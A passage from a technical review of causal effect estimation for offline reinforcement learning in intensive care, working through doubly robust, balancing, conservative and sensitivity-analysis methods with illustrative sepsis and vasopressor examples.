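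In reinforcement learning, each treatment review is like a small trial with its own time zero. Developers often divide a stay into four-hour blocks and average the measurements within each. If a doctor starts a vasopressor one hour into a block, the block's average blood pressure mostly reflects the drug's effect. A model that treats this average as the patient's state before treatment will adjust for it and remove part of the drug's benefit from the estimate. The state should therefore contain only measurements taken before the decision.

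### Estimating the effect of one decision

The obvious method is to predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment and subtract one from the other. A designer can fit separate outcome models to treated and untreated patients, or a single model that takes the treatment as an input. Both approaches need accurate predictions for the kinds of patients who rarely got the treatment. Johansson and colleagues note the argument that both can build up bias when there are many features and few patients, because designers then have to push the models towards simple patterns to stop them fitting noise.

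With 48 patient features and one treatment, a single model may shrink the treatment's small contribution to zero and predict no effect for anyone. Using separate models for treated and untreated patients can also distort the estimate, because the two models can shrink by different amounts. In the 1,000-patient example, the model for untreated patients learns mostly from mild cases. If this raises its prediction for severe cases from 50% to 60%, the treatment's ten-point benefit in those cases disappears from the estimate.

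*Inverse-propensity weighting* models the doctors' choices instead. Severe patients had a propensity of 0.8, so each of the 400 who were treated counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ patients. Mild patients had a propensity of 0.2, so each of the 100 who were treated counts as five. The treated group then represents 500 severe and 500 mild patients, with 77.5% survival. The same procedure gives 70% survival for the untreated group, a difference of 7.5 points. Weisenthal notes that a randomised trial is the special case in which the propensity is 0.5. Rare treatments again produce large weights, as with the 20 untreated patients who each counted as 50.

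The *doubly robust score* combines the two methods. With $\hat e(s)$ for the estimated propensity, and $A$ equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, the score is

$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu(s,1) - \hat\mu(s,0) + \frac{A\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(s,1)\big)}{\hat e(s)} - \frac{(1-A)\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(s,0)\big)}{1-\hat e(s)}$$

It starts with the predicted effect and adds a correction for how far the model missed the patient's actual outcome. Take a severely ill patient with a propensity of 0.8 and predicted survival of 0.6 with treatment and 0.5 without. If she gets the treatment and survives, her score is $0.1 + (1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.6$. These are the possible scores for severe patients:

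| Severe patient | Share of severe patients | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, survives | 48% | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Treated, dies | 32% | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| Untreated, survives | 10% | −2.50 | −2.40 |
| Untreated, dies | 10% | +2.50 | +2.60 |

No single score resembles the true effect, but their average is exactly 0.10. The average also stays right if either the outcome predictions or the propensities are wrong, as long as the other is right:

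| Predicted survival with and without treatment | Propensity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 (right) | 0.8 (right) | +0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 (wrong) | 0.8 (right) | +0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | +0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.02 |

"Right" here means right about the records, so the score gives no protection against unrecorded confounding.

The correction works only if the outcome model wasn't trained on the outcome of the patient being scored. A flexible model can memorise its training data and predict close to 1 for everyone who survived. Its errors are then nearly zero, so the correction is too, and the score is little more than the model's prediction. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by splitting the patients into groups, fitting the models on all groups but one, scoring the group left out, and repeating this for each group. Longitudinal data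 have to be split by patient, as in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes* (Liu, Kudela and colleagues, 2026). If a patient's noon record were in the training group and her four o'clock record in the group left out, the model could still have memorised her outcome.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of applying the correction. One adds it to the prediction, as above. The other, *targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (TMLE), adjusts the predictions until the average correction is zero. TMLE often had the smaller error when both treatments were common among similar patients. Adding the correction was more stable when one treatment was rare, which is the more likely situation among the sickest patients in intensive care.

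A reward needs an effect for each kind of patient, and individual scores are far too noisy for that. The *DR-learner* fits a model that predicts the scores from patient features. The *R-learner* starts from the usual-care prognosis $\hat m(s)$ and finds the effect function $\tau$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\big(Y_i - \hat m(s_i)\big) - \big(A_i - \hat e(s_i)\big)\,\tau(s_i)\Big]^2$$

The first bracket is the prognosis-adjusted reward from earlier. The second is the leftover treatment in Cao and Zhou's difference-of-Q method, which applies the same idea to sequences of decisions.

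*Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes both learners as doubly robust, but the R-learner is robust only to errors in the prognosis. For severe patients, the correct prognosis is 0.58 and the correct propensity is 0.8. If the model predicts a prognosis of 0.70 and the propensity is right, the R-learner still estimates the correct effect of 0.10. If the prognosis is right but the propensity is set to 0.5, it estimates an effect of 0.064.

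The DR-learner and R-learner also differ when nearly all patients in a group get the same treatment. The DR-learner magnifies the outcomes of the few who got the rare treatment, so its estimates for such groups are noisy. The R-learner weights each group by $e(1-e)$, which is 0.25 when half the patients are treated but only 0.02 when 98% are. Its estimates are steadier overall, but it may fit the sickest patients badly because they get so little weight.

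| Method | Gives the right effect if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single outcome model | Its predictions are right under both treatments | May shrink a small effect to zero |
| Separate outcome models | Both models are right | Different errors in the two models look like an effect |
| Weighting | The propensities are right | A few patients can dominate |
| DR-learner | The outcome models or the propensities are right | Noisy where one treatment is rare |
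| R-learner | The propensities are right | Nearly ignores groups where one treatment is rare |

### When blood pressure is both a result and a reason

A vasopressor given at noon raises blood pressure at four o'clock, and the four o'clock pressure influences whether the doctor gives the drug again. Blood pressure is then both a result of one treatment and a confounder of the next, which ordinary adjustment can't handle.

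Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to a random half of 800 patients at the first review. At the second review, blood pressure is low in 100 of the 400 treated patients and 300 of the 400 untreated ones. Doctors now give the drug to 75% of patients with low pressure and 25% of those with normal pressure. Patients with normal pressure have a 90% chance of survival whether or not they get the drug at this review. Those with low pressure have a 60% chance if they get it and 40% if they don't.

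How much better is it to give the drug at both reviews than at neither? Among the patients who got it twice, 75% survived, compared with 65% of those who never got it. This ten-point difference is too small because doctors repeated the drug mainly in patients who were doing badly. Adjusting for the second blood pressure reading doesn't help. The difference is 20 points among patients with low pressure and zero among those with normal pressure, and since half of all patients had low pressure, the average is ten points again. The adjustment accounts for the doctors' reasons at the second review, but it also removes the first dose's main benefit, which was to prevent low pressure. (In real data there is a further problem. A patient whose pressure is low *despite* the drug is probably sicker than one whose pressure is low without it, so comparing them misleads even if the drug does nothing.)

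*G-computation* works backwards from the last decision. With the drug at the second review, survival is 60% for low pressure and 90% for normal pressure. We then average these figures over the pressures that patients had after getting the first dose:

$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.825$$

The same calculation without the drug gives $0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.525$. The true difference is 30 percentage points, three times the estimate from either simpler comparison.

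Weighting patients by the inverse of their multiplied propensities gives the same answer. Among the 150 patients who got the drug twice, 75 had low pressure at the second review. Their chance of getting both doses was $0.5 \times 0.75$, so they represent 200 patients. The other 75 had normal pressure and a chance of $0.5 \times 0.25$, so they represent 600. Weighted survival is $(200 \times 0.6 + 600 \times 0.9)/800$, or 82.5%.

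Over longer stays, these products are subject to the curse of horizon. If doctors have an 80% chance of agreeing with a strategy at each review, a patient whose treatment has followed it for 18 reviews is counted as about 55 patients.

G-computation avoids the large weights but needs good outcome models at every step. Simulating all of a patient's future measurements is one way to do it, but this is difficult with dozens of vital signs. In *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) instead fit a chain of regressions, each predicting the next one's output. They tested this on partly simulated intensive-care data with 25 vital signs, where they knew the true outcome under every treatment sequence. With 1,000 training patients and predictions six steps ahead, their method had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.02 for a weighting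 method and 1.03 for a simulation method.

Estimating an effect with a chain of regressions is very similar to estimating a Q-function in reinforcement learning, and it has the same weakness. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* that when one neural network handles all the steps, its predictions for later steps become the training targets for earlier ones. As the network works backward, a small error in its prediction for day three can grow into a large one for day one.

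Chen and colleagues' system, D³-Net, corrects each target before the network learns from it. The correction extends the doubly robust idea over time by comparing each later prediction with the result at the following step and weighting the errors by inverse propensities. After training, the system discards the corrected targets and applies a longitudinal version of TMLE to the recorded outcomes. In their experiments, D³-Net had less bias and variance than earlier estimators built on the same chain of regressions.

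In theory, the two corrections tolerate different errors. With three decisions, there are three outcome models and three propensity models. Longitudinal TMLE works if the propensity models are right up to some decision and the outcome models are right after it, which allows four patterns of correct models. The correction used in training needs only one of the two models to be right at each decision, in any order, which allows eight. With 18 decisions, the counts are 19 and 262,144. These counts are not odds of success, and every pattern fails if the records omit the doctors' main reason for treating at even one review.

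A designer can avoid all this by measuring the effect of one decision followed by usual care, the simpler case that Cao and Zhou point out. The single-decision methods are then enough, with the patient's final outcome as $Y$.

### Hiding the treatment from the outcome model

Many neural networks that estimate treatment effects use another approach, *adversarial balancing*. An encoder compresses the patient's history into a short list of numbers, called a *representation*. One network predicts the outcome from the representation and the planned treatment. A second network, the adversary, predicts from the representation which treatment the doctor chose. The encoder is trained to make the outcome predictions accurate and the adversary's predictions inaccurate. The Counterfactual Recurrent Network (2020) and the Causal Transformer (2022) both work this way.

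The aim is to imitate a randomised trial, in which a patient's history does not predict her treatment. An outcome model for treated patients is trained on one mix of patients but has to make predictions for another. Johansson and colleagues, who supply much of the theory, prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated effect. The limit depends on the error on the observed outcomes and the distance between the treated and untreated groups, so bringing the groups closer together lowers part of it. But the guarantee requires an *invertible* representation, one from which the original features could be recovered, and the popular methods rarely enforce this.

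In the 1,000-patient example, severity is the only recorded feature, and it predicts treatment. A representation from which the adversary cannot predict treatment must therefore discard severity. The outcome network then predicts 67% survival with treatment and 82% without, so the estimated effect is again −15 percentage points.

*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) named this problem and worked out when it occurs. The encoder can safely discard which hospital a patient was in if the hospitals have different treatment habits but their patients do equally well on the same treatment. If it discards a feature that predicts only the outcome, the estimated effect is less specific to the patient but still correct as an average over a broader group. If it discards a confounder, the estimate is wrong even with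 unlimited data. The adversary pushes the encoder to discard a patient's severity along with the hospital's habits, since both predict treatment. Only training the outcome network to predict accurately pushes the encoder to keep severity.

The experiments measured how often a policy based on the estimated effects made the wrong choice. On a benchmark built from images of handwritten digits, a network without balancing was wrong 11% of the time. Light balancing raised this to about 12%, and one of the strongest settings raised it to 32%. On a smaller benchmark based on a programme for infants, balancing lowered the error rate from about 3% to 2%.

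The 2025 paper by Melnychuk and colleagues offers an explanation for such mixed results. Balancing represents patients for whom one treatment was rare as more alike, so it works well if the treatment's effect hardly varies among them. Of the paper's benchmarks, only the infant data could be expected to meet this condition. Septic shock seems unlikely to meet it, because the sickest patients almost always get a vasopressor and probably also need it most.

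Hess and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that balancing was designed to reduce noise in small samples, not to remove confounding. They argue that the Counterfactual Recurrent Network and the Causal Transformer estimate how patients with a given history at the start fared when they *happened* to get a particular sequence of treatments. In the 800-patient example, these estimates are the misleading 75% and 65%, and more data would not change them. They call it irresponsible to use such methods in medicine. Melnychuk, a co-author, was also the first author of the Causal Transformer paper. *DeepBlip* (2025) likewise describes the Counterfactual Recurrent Network's handling of confounding as heuristic.

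Defenders of balancing accept that it can lose information but think they can limit the loss. In *CAETC*, Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026) keep the adversary and add a network that reconstructs the patient's current measurements from the representation. They report better predictions than earlier methods on simulated and real data. But preserving the measurements conflicts with hiding the treatment from the adversary. If doctors decide by blood pressure, a representation that preserves blood pressure also reveals the treatment. The encoder has to compromise, and it is not guaranteed to keep the confounders and drop the rest.

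Zhang and colleagues prefer a gentler form of balancing. They argue that in sepsis, adversarial balancing suppresses the blood pressure patterns that determine who needs a vasopressor. Their method compares small random samples from the treatment groups at each training step, instead of forcing the whole groups to match. They tested how well each representation could reproduce the original measurements. For blood oxygen, adversarial balancing reduced the explained variance ($R^2$, at most 1) by 0.09, and the gentler method reduced it by 0.04. For heart rate, the reductions were 0.09 and 0.06. For measurements with little influence on treatment, such as magnesium, there was almost no reduction under either method. The reductions for blood oxygen and heart rate are real but fairly small, and blood pressure was not among the seven variables that Zhang and colleagues singled out as decisive for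 treatment.

The two kinds of balancing predicted blood pressure about equally well on patients from the same American database. When the models were applied to Dutch hospitals, the gentler kind had errors up to 11.5% lower. But these tests used outcomes under the treatments that doctors actually gave. A model can predict those outcomes well and still be wrong about what would have happened under another treatment, which a reward depends on.

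*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) directly limits how much information the representation carries about the treatment, instead of using an adversary. This should make training more stable, but the method still penalises the encoder for keeping information about confounders.

The best argument for balanced networks may be a practical one. In a partly simulated test by Hess and colleagues, who criticize these networks, the Causal Transformer had an error of 0.60, far lower than the weighting and simulation methods, even though both of those adjust properly for confounding over time. With 1,000 patients and 25 vital signs, noise caused more error than bias did. The chain of regressions had an even lower error of 0.54, so designers no longer have to accept the bias to avoid the noise.

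Designers can also keep the learned representation and drop the balancing. Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary network, then use its representation as the input to a DR-learner whose outcome and propensity models still use all the original features. If the representation has lost a confounder, the result is still a correct average for patients who share the same representation. On 77 simulated datasets with 82 features each, this method beat the ordinary network in 69% of runs. A DR-learner that used the original features throughout beat the ordinary network in only 19%, so double robustness doesn't guarantee good estimates from a few thousand patients.

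Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) suggest a check for systems that already use a balanced representation. The designer estimates each patient's odds of treatment twice, first from all recorded features and then from the representation alone, and divides the first by the second. In the 1,000-patient example, a severe patient's odds are 4 to 1 from the full record and 1 to 1 from a representation without severity, so the ratio is 4. A ratio near 1 for every patient means that the representation has kept the recorded information about the doctors' choices. A large ratio may be harmless if the encoder has removed only information about a hospital's habits. Otherwise, the designer can use the ratio to calculate a range for the effect, and when that range includes zero, the system can leave the decision to the doctor.

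## Learning cautiously when the estimate may be wrong

An estimated effect can be wrong because few patients received a treatment, or because the records omit a reason why doctors gave it. Nearly all the standard cautious methods in offline reinforcement learning address the first problem. The second, hidden confounding, needs different methods because adding patients doesn't reduce it.

### Picking the winner among noisy estimates

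Suppose ten treatments all have a true effect of zero, and a designer estimates each effect with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages +1.54. If a program picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it will therefore overestimate the gain by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two treatments and 1.97 with the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor that Tan and colleagues allow.

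Policy learning picks the treatment with the highest estimated effect, so it favours treatments whose effects are overestimated. The largest overestimates tend to be for treatments with the least evidence. Suppose ten treatments all have a true effect of zero. Nine are common, with a standard error of 0.2, and the tenth is rare, with a standard error of 2. The rare treatment has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 6% for each common one, and when it does, its estimated effect averages +1.8.

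This problem gets worse over a sequence of decisions, because the exaggeration at each step carries back into the estimated value of the step before. With ten useless treatments to choose from at each of 18 reviews, new errors each time and no discounting, the estimated value of the first state is about 28, while its true value is zero.

Treatment-effect rewards also have an error that all alternatives to the reference treatment share, because each effect is a difference from the same predicted reference outcome. If that prediction is three points too low for some group of patients, every alternative looks three points better for them than it really is.

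A designer can measure the exaggeration by re-estimating the effects of the chosen treatments on patients whose data weren't used to choose them. In the first example, the average would fall from 1.54 to zero. Re-estimating corrects the estimate of the policy's benefit but doesn't change the policy, which was still chosen by chance.

### How cautious programs discount noise

One remedy is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models fitted to different resamples of the records, and use the spread of their estimates as a standard error. The program then ranks treatments by a *lower confidence bound*, $\hat\tau - z\,\mathrm{SE}$, instead of by the estimate $\hat\tau$. With $z = 1$, a rare treatment with an estimate of +1.8 and a standard error of 2 scores −0.2, while a common one with an estimate of +0.3 and a standard error of 0.2 scores +0.1, so the program ranks the common treatment higher.

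With the usual $z$ of 1.96, independent estimates for ten useless treatments give at least one lower bound above zero 22% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5%, the rate for a single treatment, requires a $z$ of about 2.8. Ensembles can also be overconfident, since similar networks tend to extrapolate similarly.

*Batch-constrained learning*, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed in 2019, instead limits which treatments the program can recommend. In a simple version, the program estimates how often clinicians gave each treatment to similar patients and rules out any treatment they gave less than, say, 30% as often as the most common one. If 98% of the sickest patients got a vasopressor, the program cannot recommend withholding it from them.

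*Conservative Q-learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training objective so that the Q-function comes out lower for treatments the program favours more than clinicians did. In the simplest version, the estimate for treatment $a$ falls by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the program's own probability of choosing $a$, $b$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the program gives a treatment half the time and clinicians gave it 2% of the time, its value falls by $24\alpha$. If clinicians gave it 98% of the time, its value rises by about $0.5\alpha$. A rare treatment survives only if its estimated advantage is large.

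These methods fall back on different choices when the estimate is uncertain. Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning stay closer to what clinicians usually did, including their bad habits. A lower confidence bound on a treatment-effect reward favors the reference, which could mean withholding a vasopressor from a patient in shock, as in the earlier example.

### Precise, well supported and wrong

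In the confounded records described earlier, 38% of patients like the woman in septic shock survived with vasopressin and 43% survived without it, although the drug actually raises survival by five percentage points. If a database holds 100,000 such patients, 30,000 of whom got the drug, the estimated effect is −5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.7 to −4.3.

None of the methods above would detect this confounding. The members of an ensemble would make similar predictions because they all learn from the same confounded records. The confidence interval is narrow. The drug went to 30% of patients, so a batch constraint permits both options, and the penalty in conservative Q-learning is small. That penalty is based on how often doctors gave a treatment and doesn't account for their reasons for giving it, which are the source of the confounding. Data from ten times as many patients would narrow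 the confidence interval further without removing the bias.

Zhao likewise argues that conservative and implicit Q-learning limit extrapolation beyond the data but cannot recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. He treats their caution as evidence about an algorithm's statistical behaviour, not as proof that it is clinically safe.

### Limiting what a hidden factor can do

If nothing limits the hidden factor, the records are compatible with nearly any effect. A *sensitivity analysis* therefore assumes a limit and calculates which effects remain possible. The most common version in policy learning is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006.

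Let $e(s)$ be a patient's propensity for treatment given her record, and $e(s,u)$ her propensity given her record and the hidden factor $u$. The model assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$ (gamma) in either direction:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(s,u)\,/\,(1-e(s,u))}{e(s)\,/\,(1-e(s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma = 2$, a patient whose record implies a 30% chance of receiving vasopressin could have had a true chance anywhere from 18% to 46%. The model does not limit how strongly the hidden factor affects survival.

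This bounds the weight each patient can carry in inverse-propensity weighting. A weight $W = 1/e(s,u)$ equals 1 plus the inverse of the odds, so changing the odds by a factor of $\Gamma$ changes $W - 1$ by the same factor. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, write the limits as

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{e(s)} - 1\right) \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{e(s)} - 1\right)$$

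For an untreated patient, the propensity in the formula is her chance of going untreated.

In an example with 1,000 patients like the woman in shock, 114 of the 300 who got vasopressin survived (38%), as did 301 of the 700 who didn't (43%). Without hidden confounding, each treated patient has a weight of 3.33, so that the 300 stand for all 1,000. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, each weight can be anything from 2.94 to 3.80, as long as the total stays at 1,000. Survival with the drug is highest when every treated survivor has a weight of 3.80, because the survivors then represent 433 patients, or 43.3%. It is lowest, at 33.6%, when they each have a weight of 2.94. The same steps give 40.9% to 45.6% for the untreated. The effect therefore lies between $33.6 - 45.6 = -12.0$ and $43.3 - 40.9$, or about +2.5 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures.

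| $\Gamma$ | Survival with vasopressin (%) | Survival without (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 43.0 | −5.0 |
| 1.1 | 35.6 to 40.7 | 41.8 to 44.3 | −8.7 to −1.2 |
| 1.2 | 33.6 to 43.3 | 40.9 to 45.6 | −12.0 to +2.5 |
| 1.5 | 29.1 to 51.3 | 38.7 to 48.7 | −19.6 to +12.6 |
| 2 | 24.7 to 59.7 | 36.6 to 51.6 | −26.9 to +23.2 |
| No limit | 11.4 to 81.4 | 30.1 to 60.1 | −48.7 to +51.3 |

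The interval first includes zero at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.13 and the true effect of +5 at about 1.27. A fairly mild hidden factor can therefore make a helpful drug look harmful. With no limit on $\Gamma$, the interval for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide, so it can never show which treatment is better. Accounting for sampling error would widen these intervals further.

### Policies that beat a baseline in the worst case

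Kallus and Zhou use these weights to learn a policy. They compare each candidate policy $\pi$ with a *baseline* policy $\pi_0$, usually current care, and look for the policy whose gain holds up best under the least favourable weights. With higher outcomes being better, the program solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{W}\; \big[\hat V_W(\pi) - \hat V_W(\pi_0)\big]$$

where $\hat V_W(\pi)$ is the estimated average outcome under $\pi$ when patients carry the weights $W$. The inner step is quick, because the worst weights come from sorting patients by their contribution to the gain and giving the highest allowed weight to those on one side of a cut-off and the lowest to the rest.

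The baseline's gain over itself is zero whatever the weights, so if the program can choose the baseline, the learned policy's worst-case gain can't be negative. Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy then does no worse than the baseline in reality, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients, and that a clearly positive worst-case gain guarantees some improvement.

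The guarantee holds only if $\Gamma$ is large enough. Suppose vasopressin is the baseline in the example above and the designer sets $\Gamma$ to 1.1. The program switches everyone to norepinephrine alone, with a guaranteed gain of at least 1.2 points, but survival falls by five points.

A cautious learner can maximise either the worst-case outcome or the worst-case gain over a baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) sets out both objectives and notes that they give the same policy when there is no hidden confounding but can give different policies when there is. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, worst-case survival is 29.1% with vasopressin and 38.7% without, so a program that maximises worst-case survival withholds the drug. A program that protects a vasopressin baseline keeps it, because stopping could lower survival by up to 12.6 percentage points. A designer who wants a cautious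 treatment-effect reward should therefore use the lower end of the interval for the *difference* in outcomes. Subtracting one worst-case outcome from the other gives a different number, because the two worst cases rest on opposite assumptions about who got treated.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that Kallus and Zhou's original bounds are not *sharp*, meaning that somewhat narrower valid bounds exist. Kallus and Zhou let the total weight in each treatment group vary and then divide by it, which widens the interval in the example at $\Gamma = 1.2$ from (−12.0, +2.5) to (−13.5, +3.8). Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp bound, which also avoids the unstable search for worst-case weights, and extend it to gains over a baseline.

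Kallus and Zhou tested their method on 7,233 patients from the International Stroke Trial, all of whom received aspirin and a third of whom were also randomly assigned to high-dose heparin. Heparin was harmful overall on a score combining death, repeat strokes, side effects and recovery. To create confounding, they removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They trained policies on about 2,400 of the remaining patients and evaluated the policies on held-out randomised patients, with "no heparin" as the baseline.

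At small values of $\Gamma$ the robust policy behaved much like ordinary inverse-propensity weighting, and as $\Gamma$ rose it began to improve on the baseline. Between about 1.35 and 1.65 it gave heparin to between 1% and 20% of patients. The fewer patients it treated, the higher their predicted risk of death, although that prediction was not used to learn the policy. Above about 2.5 it gave heparin to practically nobody. Kallus and Zhou connect the results in the middle range with a systematic review that found little benefit from heparin but too little evidence in the highest-risk patients. That reading is plausible, but the apparent gains at large $\Gamma$ depended on five or six patients, and a hospital would have no held-back trial with which to choose the best $\Gamma$.

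A later version of the paper replaces artificial confounding with a real case. Observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that hormone therapy after menopause cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but in the parallel randomised trial, women on hormones had more heart disease. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an artificial bonus for treatment that represented its other benefits.

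With a moderate bonus, ordinary methods did harm, while the robust policy did better than treating nobody. With a large bonus, almost everyone should have been treated, and the robust policy did worse than the confounded one because it kept falling back on no treatment. This kind of caution leads to worse results whenever the baseline is the wrong treatment.

### Hidden factors over many decisions

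A hidden factor that influences every decision can bias an off-policy evaluation far more than one that influences a single decision. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that ensures survival, and the other half die. Suppose that at each review doctors treat patients with the trait 55% of the time and those without it 45% of the time. After one review, 55% of treated patients survive, compared with 45% of untreated patients. After 18 reviews over three days, about 97% of patients treated every time survive, compared with about 3% of those never treated. Even with unlimited data, an off-policy evaluation would estimate that nearly everyone survives under constant treatment, when only half would.

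Namkoong and colleagues respond by assuming that only one decision, at a known time, is confounded. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis, where an undiagnosed heart condition might delay treatment but the team follows standard protocols afterwards. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, they compared a policy that starts antibiotics at once with one that doesn't, and built in hidden confounding of strength 5. Their bounds still favoured immediate antibiotics up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, whereas a cruder bound gave out at 1.75. (Their $\Gamma$ compares two patients with the same record, following an older model by Paul Rosenbaum, so its values don't carry over to the table above.)

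The assumption suits a decision made once on arrival, but it is a poor fit for decisions about vasopressin, because doctors return to the bedside every four hours and each time see things the record omits.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, allow confounding at every step but require the hidden factor to be *memoryless*. Given the current record, it must be a fresh draw each time, unrelated to earlier treatments or to its own earlier values. The program can then work backwards as in ordinary Q-learning, taking the worst case at each step. For two treatments, the worst case has a simple form. If $Y'$ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then

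$$\bar Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y'] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y' \mid \text{worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma} \text{ of cases}\,], \qquad \alpha = b(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - b(a \mid s)}{\Gamma}$$

With $\Gamma = 2$, the second average covers the worst third of patients. For vasopressin in the earlier example, $\alpha$ is 0.65 and everyone in the worst third died, so the second average is zero and the result is $0.65 \times 38\% = 24.7\%$, as in the table. The rarer the treatment, the smaller $\alpha$ is and the more weight the worst outcomes get. With more than two treatments, the formula is still safe but can be more pessimistic than the model requires.

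Memorylessness might hold for the habits of whichever doctor is on shift, but it fails for an undrained abscess, which is still there at the next review. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note a testable consequence of the assumption, which is that the current record and treatment should predict the next record as well as the whole history does. If earlier records improve the prediction, something that the current record doesn't capture is carrying over.

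Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (August 2026) address the persistent case in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*. They start from one patient's recorded stay and look for the policy that would have done best for her if the hidden factor were as unhelpful as the limits allow. Oberst and Sontag's replays keep all of a patient's luck fixed, but Lally and colleagues keep only the hidden factor fixed and redraw the remaining chance events, except where the replay repeats the recorded treatment in the recorded state. Their limit, $\Delta$, applies to the odds of each next state after treatment, whereas $\Gamma$ applies to the odds of getting treated.

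They tested this on the sepsis simulator with diabetes as the hidden factor, present in 20% of patients. The reward was +10 for discharge and −10 for death. The recorded stays came from a policy that chose the best treatment half the time and a random one otherwise.

| Ten patients in each group | Estimated gain over the recorded stay | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 7.4 ± 10.7 |
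| Not diabetic | −0.5 ± 9.1 | 5.0 ± 7.4 |

The policies did better on average than the cautious estimates suggested. When the program ignored the hidden factor, its estimates were too optimistic, much more so for diabetics. But twenty simulated stays with such widely spread results are weak evidence. The method also assumes that the average outcome after each treatment, across diabetics and non-diabetics, is known. If doctors treat diabetics differently, an average taken from hospital records will be biased, and $\Delta$ does not correct that bias.

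### Finding the effect instead of bounding it

Extra information can sometimes identify the treatment effect itself, but each source replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with another assumption that can also be wrong.

An *instrument* is something that changes which treatment patients get but has no other connection with their outcome. Suppose chance decides which doctor is on duty. Early adopters of vasopressin give it to 50% of patients like the woman in shock, and late adopters give it to 20%. If 42.5% of these patients survive under early adopters and 41% under late adopters, the 1.5-point gap comes from treating another 30% of patients, so the effect of treatment is $1.5 / 0.30 = 5$ points. No one needs to measure severity, because both groups of doctors see the same mix of patients.

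The calculation fails if the early adopters also drain abscesses sooner. If that alone saves another 1.5 patients in 100, the estimate doubles to 10 points, because dividing by 0.30 magnifies the effect of any other difference in care. Choice of hospital, a popular instrument, has the same weakness. Even a valid instrument gives less than a treatment-effect reward needs. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* notes that when effects vary between patients, a yes-or-no instrument usually only narrows the range of possible effects. The 5 points are an average for patients whose treatment depends on who is on duty, which excludes the sickest, who get the drug whoever is on duty. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) extends the use of instruments from single treatments to evaluating policies.

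*Proxy variables* are imperfect measurements of the hidden factor. Suppose the factor is how ill the patient looked at the bedside. One proxy could be a blood test for infection, taken before the decision but reported after it, so that the result didn't influence the doctor and wasn't affected by the drug. Another could be how often nurses checked the patient in the hour before. Adjusting for the blood test alone would remove only part of the confounding, because the test is noisy. With the second proxy, we can estimate how much to scale up the correction.

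Suppose that among patients on the same treatment, each extra check is associated with a blood test result 0.5 units higher and survival 2.5 points lower. Each unit on the test, as far as it reflects hidden illness, then corresponds to 5 points lower survival. If treated patients average 2 units higher than untreated patients, their hidden illness accounts for 10 points lower survival. Their recorded survival is only 5 points lower, so the drug's effect is +5 points.

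This requires that nurses' checks don't themselves affect survival, which is doubtful if a watchful nurse catches falling blood pressure early. It also requires the proxies to capture everything the doctors acted on. A blood test for infection, for example, wouldn't reveal that a patient had asked for less aggressive treatment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add that one can't verify this second requirement from the data, and that the statistics are difficult because small errors in the proxies can cause large errors in the estimated effect. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) addresses the related problem of evaluating a policy when the records show only part of each patient's state.

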